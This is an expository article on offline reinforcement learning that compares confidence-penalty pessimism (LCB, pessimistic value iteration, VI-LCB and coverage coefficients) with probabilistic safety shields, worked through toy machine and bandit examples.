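# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning compared with conservative safety shields

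## Decision processes, fixed datasets and shields

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. Over many steps, it learns which actions lead to high total reward. Usually the agent collects this experience itself by trying actions. In offline reinforcement learning, it must learn from a fixed dataset collected in the past, with no further interaction. This is attractive when experiments are slow, expensive or dangerous. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as examples.

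Such a dataset may contain one action a thousand times, another twice and a third never, so the agent needs a rule for actions with little or no data. Two lines of research take a cautious approach. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning mostly lower the estimated value of rarely recorded actions, so that the agent picks them only if they still look good after the deduction. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems, instead build shields, which forbid an action unless a model of the environment shows it to be safe enough.

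### A machine with two speeds

Both lines of research describe the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a), which Chi and colleagues scale to between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state-action pair, or pair, is a state together with one action available in it.

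A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The action-value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes a first and follows π from then on. At least one policy has the highest value in every state, and V* and Q* denote its values.

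Suppose a machine is either working or broken. While it works, the operator can run it slowly, for a reward of 0.6 an hour and no risk, or fast, for a reward of 1 an hour and a 10 per cent chance that it breaks at the end of the hour. A broken machine stays broken and earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always running slowly has the value 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Always running fast has a value V that satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives 5.26. Running fast for one hour and slowly after that has the value 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 5.86. Running slowly is therefore slightly better, but an operator who compared only the hourly rewards would run the machine fast.

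### What a fixed dataset leaves out

The operator in this example knows the probabilities. An offline learner has only records of the form (s, a, s'), each showing that action a in state s was followed by state s'. The usual theoretical model assumes N independent records. For each one, a pair (s,a) is drawn from a distribution μ, and the next state is then drawn according to the MDP's transition probabilities. Independence is a simplification, because real logs are mostly whole runs in which one step leads to the next. The distribution μ reflects the behaviour policy, which is the policy that collected the dataset. The visit count N(s,a) is the number of records that begin with the pair (s,a), and a pair with a count of zero is called unvisited.

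A state-action pair may be missing from the dataset because the behaviour policy never chooses the action, as when a careful foreman always runs the machine slowly, or because it never reaches the state. A rarely visited pair may also be missing by chance. For example, a pair with μ(s,a) = 0.001 has a 37 per cent probability of being absent from 1,000 records. An agent that could still experiment could try the missing action, but an offline learner cannot, and more computation on the same records does not help.

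The model still needs transition probabilities for state-action pairs that are missing from the data. These values are set by convention and are not evidence about the real environment. Chi and colleagues assign an unvisited pair equal probability of leading to every state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) starts from a maximum-likelihood model that sets these probabilities to zero.

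A few observations of an action can mislead a learner more than none. Suppose the foreman's log contains three hours of running fast. The probability that the machine survived all three is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. If it did, the observed breakage rate is zero, and a learner that treats this rate as the true one computes a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for always running fast, when the true value is 5.26. Because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, this overestimate makes it run the machine fast, whereas an equally large underestimate would only have kept it on the slow setting.

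How far off can an observed frequency be? Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed frequency of a transition lies within

sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2 N(s,a)) )

of the true probability. This distance is the half-width of a confidence interval around the estimate. At δ = 0.05 it is 0.136 for 100 visits and 0.043 for 1,000. Ten times the data shrinks the interval by a factor of about 3.2, since the count sits under a square root. For the three fast hours the half-width is 0.78, so the log is compatible with a machine that breaks more often than not. At zero visits the formula gives no finite number and the interval is everything from 0 to 1.

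These figures are for a single transition. To make every interval in the model hold simultaneously, Galesloot and colleagues divide δ equally among all the transitions. This widens the intervals only modestly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 transitions, the half-width at 100 visits rises from 0.136 to 0.230.

A method can account for this uncertainty by subtracting a confidence penalty from each value estimate, with a larger penalty where there is less data. Pessimistic value iteration does this at every step of its calculation. Whether this is a good choice depends on which state-action pairs have little data.

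### Coverage of one policy, or of all

To compare a dataset with a policy one needs to know where the policy goes. The occupancy of a policy π is

d^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γ^t × Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

with the sum running over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each pair, and over all pairs it adds up to 1. For the policy that always runs the machine slowly, the pair (working, slow) has occupancy 1. For the policy that always runs it fast, (working, fast) has 0.526, and the remaining 0.474 falls on the broken state.

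*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), by Rashidinejad and colleagues, introduced the coefficient that most of the later theory relies on. Let d* be the occupancy of the optimal policy. The single-policy concentrability coefficient C* is the smallest number such that

d*(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C* for every pair.

Pairs that the optimal policy never visits do not affect C*, however well or poorly the data covers them. C* is never below 1, because d* and μ both sum to 1, so d* cannot be smaller than μ everywhere. A value close to 1 means the data resembles expert demonstrations. A value of 50 means some pair's share of the optimal policy's visits is 50 times its share of the dataset. If C* is finite, the dataset has single-policy coverage.

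Uniform coverage is much more demanding. It requires a bound on the same ratio for every policy or, as *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) defines it, for the worst policy in some class. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), early analyses of offline learning typically needed data on all reachable pairs, while later work needed only the pairs that the target policy visits. The older condition is hard to meet in any large problem. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of Go, where almost every position and move is reachable under some policy, so a dataset with uniform coverage would need to include nearly all of them.

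The two-speed machine illustrates the gap between the conditions. If the foreman only ever ran it slowly, μ(working, slow) = 1 and C* = 1, the best possible value. Uniform coverage fails, since the always-fast policy spends 0.526 of its time on a pair with no data. If the log instead contains 98 per cent slow hours, 1 per cent fast and 1 per cent broken, C* is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, while the bound that holds for all policies is 0.526/0.01, or about 53.

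The same foreman's log would be worthless if the reward for slow running were 0.5 instead of 0.6. Always running slowly would then be worth 5, less than the 5.26 of always running fast. The optimal policy would depend on a pair that the slow-only log doesn't contain, so C* would be infinite. C* measures the data against the optimal policy, which the learner is trying to find, so in general the learner cannot calculate C* from its dataset. Theorems that assume a small C* therefore assume, in effect, that whoever collected the data already did most of what a good policy does.

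### Shields

A confidence penalty changes numbers inside the learner, whereas a shield directly restricts which actions the agent may take. In each state, the shield allows a set of actions and blocks the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, drawing on work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continuously to their inputs. In their method, the designer supplies a safety rule and an abstraction of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "in the next step". The abstraction is a coarse finite model of what can happen after each action.

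An algorithm builds a game from the rule and the abstraction. The environment picks any observation that the abstraction permits, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the rule is ever broken. The algorithm finds the winning region, the set of game states from which the agent can avoid ever breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action if every possible outcome stays inside that region.

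One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between one and two litres a second, up to one litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must not overflow or run dry. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the water too close to the top.

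Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action creates a chance of a violation that no later choice can remove. The real environment may well be a different one, so the shield already includes a form of pessimism about whatever the abstraction leaves open.

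An absolute shield does not use visit counts, though. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that knowing which transitions can occur, without their probabilities, is enough for an absolute guarantee. The drawback is that the shield treats a 10 per cent risk and a one-in-a-billion risk the same way. For the two-speed machine, it would block fast running in either case, and no such shield exists where every action carries some risk.

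The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) blocks an action that is much riskier than the safest one available. An adjustable ratio between the two risks sets the limit. The shield can therefore allow dangerous actions in states where every action is dangerous, but where a riskless action exists, any ratio above zero blocks every action that carries risk. For example, if slow running has zero risk and fast running has some, the shield blocks fast running.

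The version that is now more common uses a fixed risk threshold θ. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the shield allows an action if an agent that takes it, and then acts as safely as possible, stays out of unsafe states for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. Running fast has a risk of 0.10 by this measure, because the operator can run slowly at every later step. The shield therefore blocks it if θ is 0.05 and allows it if θ is 0.20.

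The clause about acting as safely as possible afterwards allows the total risk to exceed the limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example in which the agent can take a safe action or one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster in each state, and the limit is 10 per cent over four steps. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes the risky action four times in a row has a 34 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.9⁴). Könighofer and colleagues accept this because the alternative, keeping a running account of past risk, tends to be conservative and hard to compute.

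Besides being safe, a shield is meant to be permissive, which means allowing many actions. It is maximally permissive if it blocks nothing that could safely be allowed. With a risk threshold of zero, a shield can be both safe and maximally permissive. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 there are MDPs in which no shield is both. Their counterexample for a threshold of 0.5 amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent left or right, with a safe action and a fatal one on each side. An agent that takes the fatal action on only one side dies half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes it on both sides always dies. When the agent goes left, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right, so the shield must either block a policy that is within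 the limit or allow one that exceeds it.

A shield can reduce reward even when its model is perfect. In the drone experiment of *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wind sometimes pushes a delivery drone off course, and the shields look 20 steps ahead with thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building and ended with a lower reward because the rule was too strict, not because data was missing. With either of the higher thresholds, it flew between the buildings, learned faster than with no shield, and earned more reward than with no shield or a threshold of 0.

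Missing data affects a shield when the transition probabilities are estimates. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model, and a cautious designer allows for model errors by assuming the worst probabilities the data permits. In a simple example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action's risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, so the cautious shield blocks the action. If the true risk is 10 per cent, the shield has blocked a permissible action because data was lacking.

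Given the same sparse data, a value method with a confidence penalty would lower the action's estimated value but leave it available. A large enough reward could still lead the method to choose that action, whereas a shield blocks it regardless of reward. We call pessimism harmless if the return it gives up shrinks to zero as data on one good policy accumulates. When is the penalty harmless, when is the prohibition harmless, and how much return does each give up otherwise?

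## Guarantees for value methods that subtract a confidence penalty

A bandit is a decision process with one state and one step. The agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. An offline learner gets N records of arms and their rewards and must choose one arm. Its loss is the mean reward of the best arm minus the mean reward of the arm it chooses.

The obvious rule is to pick the arm with the highest average reward in the log. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The log contains 999 pulls of A and one pull of B. If that one pull gave 1, which happens with probability 0.4, the rule picks B and loses 0.2 in expected reward. The rule's expected loss is therefore 0.08, and another million pulls of A would not reduce it, because the mistake comes from having only one pull of B. Rashidinejad and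 colleagues prove a general version in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. For any dataset size of at least 500 records and any loss below 0.3, there is a two-armed bandit in which this rule has an expected loss of at least that much.

A confidence penalty fixes this. The learner chooses the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the arm's average minus its penalty. If the penalty is the Hoeffding half-width at δ = 0.05, A scores 0.6 − 0.043 = 0.557. B scores at most 1 − 1.36 = −0.36, so the learner chooses A whatever B's single pull returned. Subtracting the same amount from both arms would not have changed their ranking.

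### Pessimistic value iteration

In a longer decision process, the value of an action depends on later values, which are estimates too, so the penalty has to enter at every step. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave the standard form of the method, pessimistic value iteration. In their setting a run lasts H steps, there is no discounting, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The dataset consists of K complete runs. The method works backwards. It sets the value after the last step to zero, V̂_{H+1} = 0, and then goes through these lines for h = H, H − 1 and so on down to 1:

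1. Estimate. For every pair (s,a), add the average recorded reward to the average of V̂_{h+1} over the next states in the records.
2. Subtract the confidence penalty Γ_h(s,a).
3. Truncate. Raise a negative result to 0, and lower a result above H − h + 1 to that number, because only H − h + 1 steps remain and each pays at most 1. The outcome is Q̂_h(s,a).
4. Act greedily. In each state, the policy π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂_h.
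5. Step back. That highest number becomes V̂_h(s), and the calculation moves to step h − 1.

In the two-speed machine example, the known rewards are 0.6 for a slow hour and 1 for a fast one. Suppose that at some step the method has already estimated the later value as 5 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. The log contains 400 slow hours and three fast ones, all without a breakage. Line 1 gives 0.6 + 5 = 5.6 for slow and 1 + 5 = 6 for fast. Because the later value can vary by 5, multiplying the half-widths of 0.068 and 0.78 by 5 gives penalties of 0.34 and 3.9. Line 2 subtracts these, leaving 5.26 for slow and about 2.1 for fast, so the policy runs the machine slowly. This is the right choice, because the true breakage risk of a fast hour is 10 per cent, which makes it worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5.

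Because line 3 sets a floor at zero, unvisited pairs get the value 0 however large their penalty, as if the agent would never earn anything again after taking that action. Line 5 carries this low value back to earlier steps. If the records contain no action for some state, that state gets the value 0, and every action that leads there looks worse.

The theory requires only that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the penalty Γ_h(s,a) is at least as large as the error in line 1 for all pairs and steps at once. This error is for a single step and takes V̂_{h+1} as given, though V̂_{h+1} may itself be far from the true value. Suitable penalties were already available, because agents that learn by exploring often add a bonus to actions they have rarely tried. Jin and colleagues subtract this bonus instead.

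These guarantees also require few assumptions about the data. Rewards and next states must come from the decision process being studied, but the data collector may have chosen actions by any rule, including one that changed as the data came in.

### Three sources of loss

Write μ(a) for an arm's true mean reward, μ̂(a) for its estimate, a* for the best arm and â for the arm the learner names. The loss μ(a*) − μ(â) is then the sum of three brackets:

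[μ̂(â) − μ(â)] + [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(â)].

Jin and colleagues call the three bracketed terms, in order, spurious correlation, intrinsic uncertainty and optimization error. When the one pull of B was lucky, the greedy rule's loss of 0.2 is the sum of 0.6 from spurious correlation, 0 from intrinsic uncertainty and −0.4 from optimization error.

For an arm fixed in advance, the average is as likely to be too high as too low, at least when the noise is symmetric. But the learner picks â because its estimate is high, so that estimate tends to be too high. This bias is the spurious correlation. If every arm has a true mean of 0 and the noise is Gaussian, the first bracket is the largest of several random errors, and a single arm with only one pull can make it large. Intrinsic uncertainty has no such bias, because the best arm does not depend on the data. Optimization error is never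 positive for a learner that picks the arm with the highest estimate.

The same decomposition holds over H steps. Let ι_h(s,a) be the exact one-step value, which is the true expected reward plus the true expectation of V̂_{h+1}, minus the estimate Q̂_h(s,a). Spurious correlation is minus the sum of ι_h along the path of the learned policy π̂. Intrinsic uncertainty is the sum of ι_h along the path of the optimal policy π*. Optimization error is the sum, also along the path of π*, of Q̂_h for the action π* takes minus Q̂_h for the action π̂ takes. It is again at or below zero because π̂ is greedy with respect to Q̂_h.

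Now suppose the penalty is valid. The estimate in line 1 exceeds the exact one-step value by at most Γ_h, so after the subtraction Q̂_h is never too high, and ι_h ≥ 0. Spurious correlation can then no longer add to the loss. The estimate also falls short by at most Γ_h, and the subtraction takes off another Γ_h, so ι_h ≤ 2Γ_h. Truncation disturbs neither inequality, since the exact one-step value itself lies between 0 and H − h + 1. What remains is the bound

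V*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 × Σ Γ_h(s_h, a_h), in expectation over the path of π*,

where s₁ is the starting state and the sum runs over all H steps.

For bandits, the proof takes one line, and *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) presents it as folklore. Whenever the confidence intervals hold, the chosen arm's true mean is at least its score, its score is at least the best arm's score, and the best arm's score is at least that arm's true mean minus twice its penalty. In the example with A and B, the loss is therefore at most 2 × 0.043 = 0.086, however little data the log contains on B.

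### Why a heavy penalty off the optimal path costs nothing

The expectation in the bound runs over the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. Any other pair has weight zero, whether its penalty is 0.1 or 1,000. A larger penalty on such a pair only makes the learner less likely to choose it, and the optimal policy never does. Only penalties on pairs the optimal policy visits can do harm, because they may make another policy look better. Even then the harm is limited, because the chosen policy's true value is at least as high as its penalized estimate.

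Jin and colleagues call this the oracle property because the loss adapts to the optimal path even though the learner isn't told which path that is. If all transitions are deterministic, each step on the path adds to the loss in proportion to 1/sqrt(N_h + 1), where N_h is the number of visits to the optimal pair at step h. The learned policy can therefore be much better than the behaviour policy. A foreman who spends 80 per cent of the hours on poor settings earns little, but the other 20 per cent may provide enough data on the good setting for the learner to find it.

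*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a 2025 survey, states that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data covers well, not only the optimal one. For every arm in a bandit, the learner's loss is at most that arm's shortfall from the best arm plus twice its penalty, so the arm with the smallest sum gives the tightest bound. If the best arm has almost no data but another arm, worth 0.02 less, has a penalty of 0.03, the learner loses at most 0.08.

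### From penalties to sample sizes

The coefficient C* turns this bound into a rate. Among N records, a pair on the optimal path gets about Nμ(s,a) visits, which is at least N d*(s,a)/C*. A penalty proportional to one over the square root of the count is then at most proportional to sqrt(C*/(N d*(s,a))). The pair's contribution to the loss is this penalty times d*(s,a), the share of time the optimal policy spends on the pair, so it is at most proportional to sqrt(C* d*(s,a)/N). An optimal policy needs only one action per state, so with S states there are at most S such terms. Since the shares add up to 1, the sum of the terms is at most proportional to sqrt(S C*/N). This bound depends on the number of actions only through logarithmic factors.

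Rashidinejad and colleagues carry this out for three kinds of problem and also prove lower bounds that hold for every method. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a randomly drawn state, called the context, and then acts once. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Problem | Loss of the LCB method, at most | Worst-case loss of any method, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* of 2 or more | sqrt(C*/N) | sqrt(C*/N) |
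| Bandit, C* between 1 and 2 | sqrt(C*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Contextual bandit, two or more contexts | sqrt(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | sqrt(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N |
| Discounted decision process | sqrt(S C*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | sqrt(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |

For contextual bandits, the two columns agree. When the data comes almost entirely from an expert, C* − 1 is close to zero and the loss falls like 1/N, so doubling the data halves the loss. When C* is larger, the loss falls like 1/sqrt(N), so halving it takes four times as much data. The S/N term comes from contexts where the best action never appears in the data.

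This table still has a gap for decision processes. Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain the fast 1/N rate only when C* − 1 is at most about (log N)/N. They conjecture that the factor C* − 1 is correct throughout and confirm this in one three-step example. The conjecture is hard to prove because an action's score also includes errors from later steps, so plentiful data on the best action does not by itself ensure that it gets the highest score.

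The constants in these proofs are far too large for practical use. The bandit version sets the penalty to sqrt(2000 × ln(2S|A|/δ)/N(s,a)), where |A| is the number of actions. With ten pairs and δ = 0.05, the penalty is still 3.5 after 1,000 visits, although no reward exceeds 1, and it takes about 12,000 visits to fall to 1. An arm with 100 visits has a penalty of about 11, so the rule prefers an arm with 1,000 visits regardless of their observed rewards. Until the dataset is very large, the rule copies the most common action. The theorem describes how the loss eventually shrinks as the dataset grows, but getting a useful policy from a modest dataset requires a smaller penalty than the one in the proof.

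### VI-LCB and the smallest possible dataset

The method in the last row of the table is VI-LCB, value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Its original penalty, like Hoeffding's inequality, depends only on the count and on the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). Chi and colleagues describe a later version with a penalty from Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of how much the next state's value varies. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a small extra term, the penalty is the larger of

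sqrt( Var(s,a)/N(s,a) ) and 1/((1 − γ) N(s,a)),

with a cap at 1/(1 − γ). Here Var(s,a) is the variance of the estimated next value under the observed transition frequencies. After a slow hour the machine always still works, so this variance is zero, and the penalty shrinks like one over the count instead of one over its square root.

The algorithm starts with all estimates at zero. In each round, it replaces every Q̂(s,a) with the reward plus γ times the average next value, minus the penalty, or with zero if the result is negative. Each round multiplies the distance between the estimates and their final values by at most γ. With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 records, a little over 100 rounds are enough. The original version used a separate part of the dataset for each round, mainly to simplify the proof, while the later version uses all records in every round.

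According to Chi and colleagues, this version finds a policy within ε of the optimal value, with high probability, once the number of records reaches the order of

S C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

up to a logarithmic factor. A lower bound of the same order shows that no method can manage with substantially fewer records in the worst case. The original analysis had (1 − γ)⁵ in the denominator, which at γ = 0.9 means 100 times as much data. The horizon remains expensive all the same: going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the requirement by 1,000 for the same ε.

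The guarantee covers every ε from 0 up to the largest possible value, so it applies to small datasets as well as large ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* notes that much of the earlier theory gave sharp results only above an enormous sample size. The required number of records can also be far smaller than the number of transition probabilities, S²|A|, which is about ten million for a process with 1,000 states and ten actions. The learner can find a good policy while most of its model is still badly wrong, because the penalty keeps the policy away from the poorly estimated parts.

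Chi and colleagues also report a refinement of C* that caps each state-action pair's share of the optimal policy's time at 1/S, where S is the number of states. Suppose there are 100 states and the optimal policy spends all its time on one pair, which makes up a tenth of the data. The ordinary C* is 10, while the refined coefficient is 0.1. The theorem holds with the refined coefficient, which makes sense because the learner has only one pair to get right.

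VI-LCB builds a model of the transitions, whereas Q-learning updates its value estimates directly from each record and so needs much less memory. *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a penalty in each update. For runs of H steps, the simple version needs on the order of H⁶SC*/ε² samples, against a lower bound of H⁴SC*/ε². A second version, which reduces the random variation in the updates, reaches the lower bound when ε is at most 1/H. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open question whether methods without a model can be optimal for every ε and still keep their memory advantage. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the minimum sample size as settled for methods with a model.

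These results are about the worst case for a given C*, and C* is a single number set by the worst-covered pair. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, keep the pairs separate. In their bound, each pair on the optimal path contributes its share of the optimal policy's visits times

sqrt( variance of the reward plus next value / (n × the pair's probability in the data) ),

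where n is the number of recorded runs. A badly covered pair therefore matters little if the optimal policy rarely goes there or if its outcome hardly varies. When everything is deterministic this main term vanishes, and the loss falls like 1/n.

The remainder of the bound is of order H³/(n d), where d is the smallest non-zero probability of any state-action pair in the data, including pairs off the optimal path. In this analysis, a useless action that appears very rarely in the log can therefore weaken the guarantee until n is large. The theorem for VI-LCB has no such term.

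### When the data misses the optimal path

All of these rates need a finite C*. Without it, some loss remains however many records there are. The foreman's slow-only log, with a reward of 0.5 for a slow hour, is an example. If fast running breaks the machine 10 per cent of the time, always running fast is the better policy. If it breaks the machine half the time, always running fast is worth only 1.82, against 5 for running slowly. The log looks the same in both cases. A learner that stays slow loses 0.26 in the first case, and one that always runs fast loses 3.18 in the second. Choosing between the two policies at random leaves an expected loss in both cases.

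Yin and Wang bound this unavoidable part. They add an imaginary state with zero reward and no exit, and send every unvisited state-action pair there. Their bound then includes the expected number of steps that the optimal policy would spend in the imaginary state, a constant that no amount of data removes. It is zero if the data covers the optimal path, and never more than H. The analysis of Jin and colleagues could give a constant of order H², which is more than a run can lose.

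The constant is still an upper bound and may be well above the actual loss. Over a six-hour shift with no discounting and a 10 per cent breakage risk, the best plan is to run fast throughout, for an expected reward of 4.69. The slow plan earns 3, so the actual loss is 1.69. The constant is 6 because it includes a possible loss of the full reward of 1 for every hour after an unrecorded action.

### Where copying the most common action does better

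In a bandit with C* below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data, so the learner can ignore the rewards and choose the arm with the most pulls. If C* is 1.5, the best arm makes up at least two thirds of the data. By the formula of Rashidinejad and colleagues, this rule's expected loss is then below 0.003 after 100 records and below one in a trillion after 500, while the LCB guarantee falls only like 1/sqrt(N).

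Changing the penalty does not solve the problem. Let the penalty be sqrt(L/N(a)), where N(a) is the number of pulls of arm a. When L is close to zero, the LCB rule picks the arm with the highest observed average reward, and when L is huge, it picks the most-played arm. To match the exponential rate at C* = 1.5, L would have to grow like some power of N. But at C* = 6 there is a bandit where the rule's loss is at least of order sqrt(L/N), so with the same L the loss would shrink too slowly. No single choice of L is rate-optimal both for C* below 2 and for C* above 2, and the learner generally does not know which case applies. Always picking the most-played arm is not a safe default either, because it fails completely once C* is above 2.

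This conflict disappears when there are two or more contexts. LCB is then optimal up to logarithmic factors for every C*, whereas copying the most common action can fail even when C* is below 2. The best actions still make up most of the log overall, but the data on bad actions may all lie in one context, where a bad action can be as common as the best one. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a case in which the copying rule's loss never falls below C* − 1, however much data arrives. LCB's weakness in plain bandits is therefore a poor argument against using it in decision processes, which nearly always have more than one state.

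### Whether pessimism is optimal

Jin and colleagues describe pessimism as both efficient and minimax optimal, meaning that its worst-case loss is as small as any method can achieve, up to factors that depend on the horizon and the size of the problem. Their upper and lower bounds are both sums along the optimal path and differ by these factors.

Xiao and colleagues dispute that worst-case guarantees favor pessimism. They study bandits with fixed counts and rules that add α/sqrt(n) to the average of an arm with n pulls, then pick the arm with the highest total. A negative α gives the pessimistic rule, LCB, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an optimistic rule, UCB, which picks the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. They prove that for every α in a suitable range around zero, the worst-case loss is of order 1/sqrt(n_min) up to logarithms, where n_min is the count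 of the least-sampled arm. No rule can do substantially better, so the three kinds of rule are equally good by this standard.

This result is consistent with the greedy rule's failure at the start of this section because the two results compare different sets of problems. If the log still has 999 pulls of A and one of B, but B now always gives a reward of 1, the greedy rule picks B and loses nothing, while LCB picks A and loses 0.4. Among all bandits with these counts, each rule therefore does badly on some. Rashidinejad and colleagues restrict the set by limiting C*. In the new bandit, the best arm has a thousandth of the data, so C* is about 1,000 and guarantees for small C* don't cover it. LCB's advantage depends on the assumption of good coverage.

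In the individual bounds of Xiao and colleagues, plenty of data on one good arm is enough for LCB. UCB needs plenty of data on every arm worse than some good arm, so that it can rule those arms out. The greedy rule needs both. In simulations with 100 arms, LCB did best when the log concentrated on the best or the tenth-best arm. UCB did best when the log contained the top arm, or the top ten, only a few times and the other arms much more often.

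Xiao and colleagues estimate how often LCB has a better bound than UCB when a random subset of the arms has unlimited data and every other arm has one pull. With two arms, LCB has the better bound at least half the time. With ten arms, five of them well sampled, it has the better bound at least 99.6 per cent of the time, because UCB's is better only if the well-sampled arms are exactly the five worst. The calculation compares upper bounds, but simulated losses showed the same trend. It also assumes that an arm's quality does not affect how often it appears in the log. LCB would have the better bound more often if a competent collector gathered the data, and less often if the collector kept choosing bad arms.

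Xiao and colleagues prove that no single rule does nearly as well on every bandit as the best rule for that bandit. For any rule, there are two-armed bandits on which its loss, divided by that of the best minimax-optimal rule for the case, grows without limit as data accumulates. The proof uses two bandits that mirror each other. A rule that favours one arm does exponentially better on one bandit but worse on the other.

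One criterion does favour pessimism. It divides the loss in each bandit by the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best arm's mean, even if told which arm is best. For LCB, this ratio stays below a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. For the greedy rule and UCB, it grows faster than that on some sequences of datasets. A large loss counts for little when LCB misses a best arm that was pulled only once, because nobody could have estimated that arm's value well, but it counts heavily when the greedy rule passes over a best arm that was pulled 999 times.

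The criterion does not show that pessimism is best in general. It nearly restates the penalty bound, which limits the loss to twice the uncertainty about the best choice, and Xiao and colleagues offer it only as a characterization of pessimism. It is still the appropriate test of whether pessimism is harmless, because this also depends only on the data about one good policy. LCB passes the test, but a single poorly sampled arm can make the greedy rule and UCB fail it.

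### Coverage conditions in newer settings

Work since 2025 has extended single-policy guarantees to new settings, and in some of them single-policy coverage is a stronger requirement than it first seems. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) studies agents that maximize their average reward per step over an endless run. Earlier guarantees in this setting assumed single-policy coverage but also depended on how every other policy behaves, such as how quickly each one settles into its long-run pattern. This paper gives the first bound that depends only on the target policy.

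They also show that data from the states the target policy keeps visiting in the long run is not enough. The dataset must also cover the temporary states that the policy passes through only on its way there, because an agent that starts in one of them without data may never reach the good region. These states make up zero share of long-run visits, so a coefficient like C* based on long-run shares would ignore them. Discounting hides this problem because the discounted occupancy gives early steps a positive weight.

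Records may also contain only a total score for each run instead of a reward for each step. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* reports a 2025 result that regression on whole runs recovers substitute rewards for individual steps. The number of samples needed depends on single-policy coverage of state-action pairs, which is a much weaker requirement than coverage of entire runs. However, if the score is a nonlinear function of the run, learning may need impractically many samples even with single-policy coverage.

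When there are too many states to count visits, the learner has to generalize from one state-action pair to another. Jin and colleagues treat the linear case, where a list of features describes each pair, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their penalty is smaller when the data represent a pair's features well. If every pair has its own feature, the penalty reduces to a constant divided by sqrt(N_h(s,a) + 1). Otherwise, even an unvisited pair can have a small penalty if the data contain enough pairs with similar features. Single-policy coverage still suffices in the linear case.

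Beyond the linear case, guarantees require other conditions besides coverage. *A Tutorial* lists one combination known to work as single-policy coverage, Bellman completeness and an extra assumption on the rewards. Bellman completeness requires that a one-step update of any function the learner can represent is also a function it can represent. A weaker requirement is realizability, which means that the learner can represent the true value function. If realizability holds only for a single policy, single-policy coverage is not enough. If it holds for all policies and the data consists of whole runs, it is not known whether single-policy coverage is enough, though the tutorial's author suspects that it is.

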